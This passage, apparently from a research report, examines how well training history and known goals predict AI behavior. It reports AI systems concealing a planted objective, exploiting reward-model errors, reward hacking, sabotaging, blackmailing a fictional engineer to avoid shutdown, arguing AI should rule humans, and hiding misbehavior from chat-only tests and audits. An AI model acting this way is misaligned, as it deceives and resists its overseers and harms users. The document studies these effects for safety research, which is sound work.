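Brown and Young measured preferences on a much larger scale, in 298 agents. They trained each agent in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring. Some training pipelines had one stage and others had two. Some also added a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new color, green, and two new shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. Four colors and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each pair became a test environment in which every agent ran for 100 episodes, and in each episode it could reach one object, the other or neither.

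They summarized each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that chess federations use to rate players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $E_A$ and $E_B$, the chance that the agent picks $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points, for example, means a 76% chance. "Neither" also counts as an object, with a score fixed at zero. Most objects scored below zero because agents usually ignored objects unlike the ones they had trained on.

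Brown and Young tested whether the scores could forecast preferences by fitting them to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and predicting the rest. Excluding near ties, they correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The predicted probabilities were off by about nine percentage points on average.

A forecast from a known goal is unlikely to do much better, but this forecast has a narrow scope. Each object appears in 23 pairs, so before the scores were used to predict a new pairing, the agent had typically faced each of the two objects in about 17 other pairs. The result shows that these agents have stable preferences that carry over from one choice to the next, but not that anyone could have learned those preferences from the agents' behavior in training.

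### Forecasting from training history

Brown and Young make their second forecast without testing the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, takes a description of the training pipeline and simulates how the agent's preferences develop. The simulation uses ten variables, one for each color and shape, in place of a network with 4.8 million parameters.

In the model, an object's value is the value of its color plus the value of its shape. Given two objects with values $V_a$ and $V_b$, the agent reaches the first with probability

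$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V_a}}{e^{V_a} + e^{V_b} + 1}.$$

The 1 stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of zero.

Simulated training increases $p + \tau h(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of reaching the goal, $h$ measures uncertainty about the outcome, and $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus for that uncertainty. Without a distractor, the increase ends when the goal's value reaches a target of $1/\tau$.

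How this value divides between color and shape depends on their saliency, or how readily the network learns to value each. In the simplest version of the model, every feature $f$ has its own saliency $s_f$, and a stage of training changes its value by

$$\Delta v_f = \frac{s_f^2}{s_{\text{color}}^2 + s_{\text{shape}}^2}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - V_{\text{goal}}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{goal}}$ is the goal's value when the stage begins.

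Suppose an agent trains on a red cross. Shape has a saliency of 2, color has a saliency of 1, the target is 4, and all values start at zero. The squared saliencies are 4 and 1, so the cross shape gets four-fifths of the target, or 3.2, and red gets the remaining 0.8. A blue cross is then worth 3.2 and a red ring 0.8. The model forecasts that the agent will choose the blue cross 88% of the time, the red ring 8% and neither 4%.

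Suppose a second stage trains the same agent on a red ring. The ring already has a value of 0.8 because it is red, so training adds only the remaining 3.2 and divides it in the same proportion.

| Feature | Red cross only | Red cross, then red ring | Red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.8 |
| Cross | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 2.56 | 3.2 |

The agent's most recent goal was a ring, but the model forecasts that it will choose a blue cross over a blue ring, by 64% to 34%. Reversing the two stages would reverse the forecast. If the second goal had been a blue ring, which shares no feature with the red cross, the order would not have mattered.

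Brown and Young found all these effects in their trained agents. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Features that appeared in both stages gained value, and the new feature in the second stage gained less than it would have without the first stage. Order mattered mainly when the two goals shared a feature. In some pipelines, reward didn't drop when the goal changed, because the agent already pursued one of the new goal's features.

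Psychologists who study conditioning call a similar effect blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the animal already expects the food. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which explains blocking this way.

The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. Without this, it could predict little about green objects, circles or hollow diamonds, which never appeared as goals. In the fitted model, for example, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings.

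### Comparisons with simpler models

A forecaster can't work out the saliencies from a description of the training. Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, shared by all agents, to the test results. To forecast a new agent's preferences, they therefore needed test results from other agents but none from the new one.

The researchers compared the full model with several alternatives. The first two columns of the table give the average loss, which measures how far the forecast probabilities were from the observed frequencies, with zero being perfect. The first column is for training pipelines held out from fitting. For the second, the researchers fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage and then forecast those trained in two. The last column gives the share of preferred objects that the model identified when fitted to all the data, ignoring episodes in which the agent reached neither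 object.

| Model | Held-out pipelines | One stage to two stages | Preferred object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 78.6% |
| Values combinations of features, without cross-effects | 0.164 | 0.201 | 77.3% |
| Has no cross-effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 75.3% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 71.7% |
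| Gives all three outcomes equal odds | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

Forecasting two-stage agents from one-stage agents is the hardest test here, because the model had never been fitted to an agent whose goal changed. Its loss was still half that of a forecast of equal odds. Using only the last stage worked much worse, so an observer who knows only an agent's latest training lacks a lot of useful information. The order of the stages mattered less. Ignoring it barely affected the forecasts for held-out pipelines, although it made the forecasts from one stage to two worse by a larger amount.

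Brown and Young also report that the full model identified the preferred object 87.71% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 89.73% from known preferences, because the model's forecasts include "neither" as an outcome, while the Elo forecasts compare only the two objects. When only the two objects are compared, the model scores 79.0%, about eleven points below the Elo forecasts. The model's two figures probably differ because of which pairs count as near ties. An agent that reaches one object in 6% of episodes and the other in 2% has almost no preference if "neither" is included, but a 75% preference if only the two objects are compared.

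Both of the model's percentages also come from forecasting the same agents it was fitted to. This probably makes the model look only slightly better than it is, since its loss rose from 0.151 to 0.153 on held-out pipelines.

An agent's preferences therefore predict its behavior better than its training history does, but training history is still a good predictor. Brown and Young calculated that an additive model of this kind could reach a loss no lower than 0.125, even if it were fitted directly to each agent's own test results. The full model achieved nearly nine-tenths of the possible improvement over equal odds.

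### Why shape won here and color in 2022

In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually influenced choices more than color, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. But the result depended on the particular shape and color. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

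The fitted model gives each feature a strength, which corresponds to the squared saliency in the example above. The cross is the strongest at 8.9, followed by the ring and plus sign at 6.1. Blue (4.8) and red (4.5) are both stronger than the diamond (3.5). Black has only 1.6, which makes sense because the maze walls are also black. A test with one color and one shape, like the yellow gem against the red line, can't establish a general preference for color or for shape.

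Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. They cite Ritter and colleagues, who tested a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. When matching an object by either shape or color, the network chose shape 68% of the time with one set of pictures and 97% with another. The strength of this preference varied considerably between networks that differed only in their seed, though they classified photographs almost equally well.

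The type of network can't be the whole explanation, because Langosco and colleagues' agent also had a convolutional network. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) built convolutional networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images but very different accuracy on images with reversed brightness, which keep the shapes but change the colors. They concluded that a preference for shape is not intrinsic to convolutional networks.

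Several results suggest that the agents would favor color. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network on simple images in which color, shape, size and orientation all predicted the right answer equally well. All three kinds relied mainly on color. One reason may be that color is easy to detect. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) points out that a network can identify a color from a single pixel but needs many pixels to identify a shape. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that color is easier to recover than shape even from the activity of untrained networks.

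A better explanation may be how clearly each feature appears in the image. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this a feature's availability. When they trained a network on images containing a circle and a square whose colors both indicated the answer, it relied more on the larger object, even if that object's color was less reliable. In the 2022 mazes, the line and gem often shrank to a few pixels, enough to show a color but hardly a shape. Brown and Young drew each object in a 16-by-16-pixel square, which is large enough to tell a cross from a ring easily.

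Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents chose the yellow gem over the red line even though the shapes were clearly visible, so size alone doesn't explain their results. The color channels help explain this choice, because yellow shares one channel with red and another with green. Brown and Young's agents didn't face that ambiguity, since their red, green and blue each use a single channel. Shrinking the objects in Brown and Young's mazes would be a good test of the whole explanation, which predicts that color should then matter more.

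### How far the method reaches

Brown and Young used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. They trained each agent with only one seed, which is a concern given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results. If the agents started from different random weights, the model's success suggests that chance had only a modest effect on their preferences, since a description of the training can't reveal how chance affected a particular run. Measuring that effect would require repeated runs of the same pipeline.

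The researchers also had an unusually complete list of possible goals, because they had drawn every object themselves. The model assumes that an agent assigns one value to an object's color and another to its shape, then adds the two. It can't represent the mouse that went for cheese more often when the cheese was near the corner, because the model doesn't include an object's location.

Within these limits, the method could make a hazard list more useful. Suppose "pursues blue objects" is on the list, and a tester checks for it in the agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. If the tester uses mazes like those in the second stage, the agent goes to the red cross every time and passes. The training history gives the tester a reason to put something blue in the maze.

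## The language model trained to please reward models

Brown and Young could list every goal their maze agents might have learned. Nobody can do this for a language model, but researchers can choose a goal and train the model to pursue it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever reward models score highly, then tested whether that description predicted its behavior in situations it had not been trained on.

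Developers use reward models to train chatbots on human preferences. People rate sample answers, the reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot can sometimes earn a high score with a bad answer.

### Reading about 52 errors and practicing 47

Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes. In one, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even omelette recipes. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which later repeated the experiment, gives more examples from the list. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to unnecessary decimal places and unidiomatic Python variable names, and lower scores to health advice that encourages the user to see a doctor.

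The researchers generated many documents about these errors, in the style of blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, and trained Haiku on them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, using both imitation of examples and reinforcement learning, and held out the other five. Haiku readily admitted that it was seeking high scores, so they also trained it to conceal this.

Sam Marks explained in a comment that the documents alone didn't make Haiku exploit the errors, and that the second phase of training was needed. That phase covered only 47 errors, and a model could score perfectly on it by learning 47 separate habits, by learning to do everything the documents describe, or by learning to do whatever reward models score highly. Each possibility leads to a different forecast of how the model will behave in new situations.

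| Situation | Repeats 47 habits | Does what the documents describe | Does what reward models score highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 47 practiced errors | Exploits it | Exploits it | Exploits it |
| One of the five held-out errors | Ignores it | Exploits it | Exploits it |
| A new error described only in the prompt | Ignores it | Ignores it | Exploits it |

Haiku also exploited the five held-out errors. Marks and colleagues argue that nothing links the 52 behaviors except that reward models supposedly score them all highly, so a model that adopts the held-out five must be doing it for the score. It is hard to see why practice at putting chocolate in recipes would otherwise make a model misname its variables. The result is therefore strong evidence against the explanation that Haiku just learned 47 separate habits.

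It doesn't separate the other two descriptions, because all 52 behaviors also appear in the same set of documents. Haiku may have needed practice to start acting like the AIs in its documents, and then copied all of their behavior. This is plausible given an earlier result. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 40,000 documents about an AI called PRISM-4 that showed some odd behavior in fictional tests. When prompted to act as PRISM-4, the models showed that behavior too, without having practiced it.

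The new errors described in the prompt provide the better test. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned that reward models prefer, for example, bullet points. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer used bullet points. For comparison, they attributed the same kind of preference to others, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. A model that only picks up suggestions from its prompt should respond equally to all of these preferences, while one that pursues high scores should respond more to those of reward models.

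Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that training widened the difference between the two by 11 percentage points in Haiku. This supports "does what reward models score highly" over both alternatives, since neither the documents nor the practice had mentioned these preferences. But the effect is modest. If Haiku always did what reward models favor and ignored everyone else's tastes, the difference would be close to 100 points for any feature it rarely used otherwise. Haiku fell far short of that, unless the difference was already very large before training. Knowing the goal would have helped someone predict which way Haiku's answers would shift, but their prediction of a single answer about a single article would often have been wrong.

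### The same goal in another model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They used the same documents, then trained the model to exploit the errors by a simpler method, again holding out five. For each prompt, they sampled several answers and counted how many errors each one exploited. They paired the two answers with the highest counts with the two lowest and used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model to favor the better answer in each pair. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, DPO in simplified form increases

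$$\log \pi(y^{+} \mid x) - \log \pi(y^{-} \mid x),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the answer with the higher count and $y^{-}$ the one with the lower.

The researchers tested the model with 100 prompts for each of ten errors, five practiced in training and five held out. After DPO, the model exploited both kinds much more often. Another version, trained simply to imitate the high-scoring answers, exploited the practiced errors more often. However, it exploited the held-out errors less often than it had after reading the documents but before any practice.

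The two models read the same documents and practiced the same errors, but only one behaved as someone would predict from the goal. An observer who knew the goal the researchers were trying to instill, but not how they had trained each model, would have made the same prediction for both.

The researchers suggest that a leak in their data caused the difference. If chocolate was one of the held-out errors, for example, they meant to remove every conversation in which it could have come up, but their filter may have missed some ordinary recipes without chocolate. A model that imitates those answers learns to leave chocolate out. With DPO, both answers in a pair lack chocolate, so its absence barely affects the expression above, and the model learns mainly from the errors that only one answer exploits. If this is right, the failure reveals little about imitation in general, but it does show that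 a few stray examples can make a forecast wrong without leaving any sign in the behavior the model practiced.

The DPO version did much worse on new errors described in the prompt. Its preference for the reward model's tastes over other people's grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence for Llama fits a model that does what the documents describe about as well as one with the broader goal of pleasing reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the held-out errors that the model has internalized the broader goal.

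They also looked for a shared cause inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, some of which a person can interpret. One feature became active on the documents and also when the model added a country's population in parentheses, used needless decimals, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote, all of which are on the list of errors. This is decent evidence that the model doesn't treat the behaviors as unrelated habits. But it can't show whether the model connects them through reward models or just through the documents, and in the original Llama the same feature responded to chemistry terms and other technical text.

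### Whether the forecast could have failed

Marks and colleagues define an objective by consistent behavior across settings, much as this report uses the word "goal". One could object that if having the objective simply means exploiting errors in new settings as well as old ones, then "it has the objective, so it will exploit the new errors" is true by definition, and it would be unimpressive for that prediction to come true.

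The objection is right about what the word means, but the definition didn't guarantee the experiment's result. Before the test, the researchers had a model that exploited 47 errors, and it might not have exploited five more, as the imitation-trained Llama shows. The definition only determined how they would describe the result. If Haiku had ignored the held-out errors, they would have said that it lacked the objective, and the statement "models with this objective exploit new errors" would still have held. The prediction that could have failed was that a model trained in this way would have the objective.

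The five held-out errors helped to establish the goal, so its predictive value has to be tested in another setting. One such test used new errors described in the prompt, and the forecast did only moderately well. Another could use a prompt announcing that developers had fixed the chocolate error. A model pursuing high scores should then leave chocolate out of its omelettes, while one that copies the documents might keep adding it.

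Marks and colleagues set out to build a model with this goal, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released the version that generalized better. Because of this selection, their success, like Shah and colleagues' demonstrations, doesn't show how often a planted goal predicts behavior the model didn't practice in training, or how often models come to seek reward when nobody has planted the goal.

### Four teams and a list of 52 behaviors

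Marks and colleagues then gave the model to four teams of researchers who knew nothing about its training, to test whether they could discover its goal. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviors with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behavior to errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviors.

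The teams found many odd behaviors. The model put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, gave a vague explanation about depth of flavor. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When a team started the model's answer with the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad, the model sometimes continued with a reminder to itself not to mention reward models.

Three teams found the cause of the model's odd behavior and could also list what else it did for the same reason. The fourth team had seen only the odd behavior and could not explain it. At first sight, this seems an ideal comparison between knowing a model's goal and knowing only the behavior that goal produces.

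The three successful teams also had access to the training data, and the fourth did not. That count is weak evidence that access mattered, because even if it made no difference, the one failure would have been the fourth team's one time in four. Marks and colleagues provide better evidence by describing how the successful teams did it. The teams found the small set of documents about reward models' errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

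Those teams therefore looked the behaviors up, and nobody could have worked them out from the goal alone. The goal of doing what reward models score highly doesn't imply putting chocolate in omelettes, because real reward models aren't known to score chocolate highly. The forecast also requires knowing what the model had learned about reward models, just as predicting where Levine's pizza drone will land requires knowing what is wrong with its map. A fair comparison would need a fifth team that was told the goal but denied access to the documents. That team would have known what to ask, but it might have had trouble getting answers from a model trained to keep quiet.

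The documents also made the goal easier to find. Given an empty prompt, the model produced text about reward models' errors 2.4% of the time. Marks called this an artifact of the training and expected that the rate would have been about zero if the researchers had mixed the documents into the model's original training data. A commenter on the post doubted that the methods would work if a model acquired its hidden behavior during reinforcement learning, with no documents to find. Marks agreed that the explicit discussion of the goal in the training data was plausibly quite important.

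*AuditBench* supports this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models. They trained some models on documents about the behavior and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained all the models not to confess, some more strongly than others. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. Using only ordinary chat, it named the planted behavior in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which had a second AI write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%, and to 86.6% among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from conversations, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training.

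### What tests for listed hazards would have found

The model's main symptoms, such as unpleasant recipes for chocolate sushi, aren't hazards that a safety team would think to list. Sabotage is more typical of such lists, and auditors can detect it in at least some cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor and an AI assistant five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of the others. A similar audit would presumably have correctly cleared the reward-model pleaser of sabotage, but it would have given no one a reason to test the model's recipes.

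However, one of the 52 errors, the one about doctors, is dangerous. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues wrote test questions for it, including one from a user who has been vomiting blood for two days and wants home remedies. If "gives dangerous medical advice" were on the hazard list, one such question might well expose the error. The developers could then fix the medical answers, but they would still know nothing about the other 51 behaviors. Someone who knew the goal and had read the documents could have predicted the medical failure before any user fell ill.

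Knowing the goal also helps reveal a hazard that would otherwise be hard to think of. If a web page in the prompt mentions what reward models like, the model's answer may shift in that direction, so an outsider could influence the answer by writing such a page. The 11-point result suggests the influence would be limited.

*AuditBench* includes a rough comparison between preset scenarios and open-ended questioning. In one condition, the investigator could read transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in scenarios written in advance. The 106 standard scenarios mostly give the model opportunities for serious sabotage. With these transcripts, the investigator scored 30.9% overall, slightly worse than with chat alone. It was much better at detecting models that defer too readily to users, naming that behavior in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17. But it named a planted concern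 for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. The scenarios helped the investigator detect the behaviors they happened to bring out, but seem to have drawn its attention away from others.

### Naming a behavior and predicting one

In most later audits, the auditor succeeds by naming what the researchers planted. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent solved the four teams' game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when it could pool findings from many runs. *AuditBench* also scores auditors on whether they name the planted behavior. Neither study checks whether an auditor who has found the behavior can predict when it will next appear, though a correct name ought to help.

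Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measure prediction using behaviors that nobody planted. In one example, the language model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI investigator guessed that the parameter names, "max" and "min", were misleading it. That explanation implies that renaming the parameters "a" and "b" should remove the error. After the change, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

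The researchers collected many experiments like this one and asked another AI to predict their results. They gave it the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and it estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions of these ordinary behaviors, although all three had helped auditors find planted ones in earlier work. The tools' output almost always touched on both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but it hardly ever connected them. The researchers checked one tool's output for explicit statements that the feature caused the behavior, and found them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

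Forecasting is harder still when the forecaster knows what developers trained a model to do but has no documents that tie one behavior to another. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation or risk-taking, and measured the side effects on the other traits in a set of 24. These side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects from a description of the experiment, and compared its forecasts with the results using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation.

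| Forecast of side effects from imitation training | Rank correlation with the results |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A prompt instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best conditions | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in humans | 0.32 |

The best forecasts came from running the experiment on a different model, which is closer to Brown and Young's approach than to reasoning from a goal. The training method mattered, as it had for Llama. When Hunter and colleagues instilled the same traits by reinforcement learning, the side effects correlated at only 0.42 with those from imitation.

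In the reward-model experiment, the researchers had themselves written the connection between the behaviors, so they knew which ones to test for. Without a known connection, even a pleasant-sounding target can mislead. When Hunter and colleagues used imitation training to make their three models cooperative, all three became more punitive, more willing to comply with harmful requests, and less caring toward the user. Judging from human psychology, a developer would have expected the opposite of the last two changes, and so would have had little reason to check for them knowing only that a model had learned to be cooperative.

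## Language models trained and tested against listed misbehavior

Training a language model on one narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere far more than Hunter and colleagues' trait training did. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and got code with a security flaw but no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, as expected. But it also gave dangerous or illegal advice in reply to everyday questions, and sometimes produced arguments that AI should rule over humans.

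The researchers put eight open-ended questions to the model and had another language model score the answers for harm. They counted 20% of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, about 50% were misaligned. They call this effect emergent misalignment and write that it surprised even researchers in the field.

### Refusing harmful requests

A tester checking whether the insecure-code model was dangerous might first see whether it helps with openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues found that such models typically still refuse them. They also tested models trained to stop refusing, which complied with harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misbehavior. A developer whose model passes a test for complying with harmful requests therefore learns very little about whether it gives harmful answers to innocent questions, and vice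 versa, even though the two sound like nearly the same item on a hazard list.

Training on secure code caused no broad misbehavior, and training on the same insecure code apparently caused none either when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers hypothesize that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content, since someone who secretly adds a security flaw to a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes one at a teacher's request is just being helpful.

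Knowing a goal would probably not have improved the prediction. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehavior as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and they distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. GPT-4o answered the test questions acceptably four times out of five, so a forecaster who assumed its goal was to do harm would usually have been wrong. Other researchers studied a similarly trained network and found that training on insecure code strengthens a feature they labeled a "toxic persona". This finding helps testers decide what kind of behavior to test for, but not predict which answers will be bad.

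The form of the question helps more. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python strings, every insecure-code model misbehaved more often, including some that had not misbehaved on the original questions.

### Fixes that work until the prompt resembles the training data

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used this effect to test three proposed remedies: diluting the bad training examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and adding a line to the training prompts that makes the bad behavior look acceptable. All three greatly reduced misbehavior on the standard questions. The researchers then asked questions that contained a cue from the bad training data.

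One test of dilution used thousands of recipes in which fish dishes always contained a poisonous ingredient and other dishes never did. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. One of those questions comes from a user who is bored on a road trip. When the road trip was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The misaligned answers weren't confined to food. A question about making quick money in the maritime industry produced them 4.3% of the time.

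The next table shows this result and others from the same study. In the insecure code and benign chat rows, the cue was an instruction to give the answer as a Python string. In the teaching row, it was a note that the request was for a class.

| Training | Model | Standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% ordinary recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% (fishing-trip question) |
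| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row revises Betley and colleagues' earlier conclusion. Models trained on insecure code for teaching had seemed fine because the test questions didn't mention a class. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

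A passed test did forecast something in each case, namely how the model would answer similar questions without the cue. Suppose a share $q$ of the prompts in real use contains the cue, and the model misbehaves at a rate $r_1$ with it and $r_0$ without it. The overall rate is then

$$(1-q)\,r_0 + q\,r_1 .$$

The standard questions don't contain the cue, so they measure only $r_0$. For GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code, $r_0$ is below 0.4% and $r_1$ is 22.3%. If one prompt in ten contained the cue, the overall rate would be between 2.2% and 2.6%, more than five times the rate on the standard questions. Asking those questions another ten thousand times would make the estimate of $r_0$ more precise but would not measure $r_1$.

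The remedies still deserve more credit than this suggests. The 0.41% rate after training on 10,000 benign chats amounts to about ten bad answers in 2,400. With the same cue, a model trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% benign chat gave misaligned answers 25% of the time. Training on benign chat afterwards therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the misbehavior, hidden or not. Dubiński and colleagues say the remedies may be worth using, provided developers know their limits.

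### Cues that nobody would guess

Someone who had seen the training data could have guessed that fish might matter. The cues left by inoculation prompting are harder to guess. This remedy adds a line to the training prompts telling the model to misbehave, which is meant to give it less reason to learn misbehavior as its default.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small dataset to answer as a notorious dictator when a question has a certain format. Without inoculation, the models gave the dictator's name as their own 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked for their name without that instruction, four of the ten never gave the dictator's name, and three gave it at most 1% of the time.

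Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%, as expected, since the training had tied the persona to that sentence. But an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and produced the persona up to 90% of the time in others that differed only in their random seed. A forecaster with the complete training data would have struggled to predict that difference.

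With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test prompt closely resembled the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues therefore present these results as examples of what can happen, not as a reliable pattern.

The experiments also used simpler training than the kind for which Anthropic has adopted inoculation. In Anthropic's training, models write out their reasoning first and learn by reinforcement from their own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues approximated these two differences separately, using models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers with written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But the rate also fell to 6.3%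 when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the empty markers around it, so it isn't clear how much the reasoning itself contributed.

### Safe in chat, less safe as an agent

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic case, in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. The models exploited loopholes to get high scores without doing the tasks properly, which is called reward hacking. Like training on insecure code, this led to broad misbehavior.

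The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, based on human preferences about chat answers. Dubiński and colleagues report that misbehavior fell to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the earlier misbehavior remained on tests where the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 10% of agent tasks would still do so in up to 7%. A developer who had run only the chat tests would have missed this remaining misbehavior.

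MacDiarmid and colleagues had better results when they used inoculation prompting during the reinforcement learning itself, reducing the broad misbehavior by 75 to 90%. But their tests didn't include the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining misbehavior might appear when it is included.

Something similar had already happened with Anthropic's released Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all of the models' safety training was chat without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. In the blackmail scenario, the model reads and sends emails. Kutasov and colleagues think its safety training hadn't covered anything close enough, so it fell back on what it had learned from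 ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly.

This explanation fits the results of a scenario about sabotaging research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A business that builds a product on such a model may well rename it, so a test that always used "Claude" would have underestimated how often the model misbehaves.

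### Training on cases like the test

The blackmail scenario is a honeypot, a test that gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of three honeypots, which tested whether the model would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

They first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test and trained the model on transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave. In later versions, the assistant also explained its ethical reasons for declining. Finally, they trained the model on chats quite unlike the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The table gives the amounts of training text in millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

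| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Rate of taking the bait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declines in cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Declines in cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advises users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models did equally well on the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, which looks for a wider range of misbehavior in situations unlike the honeypots, and the model trained on advice did best in it. In general, they found that training on cases like the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehavior in the separate audits. They call this risky because it makes the remaining misbehavior harder to detect.

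Anthropic had trained one generation of released models on such cases. This training brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in size and in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one, but it supports the same conclusion.

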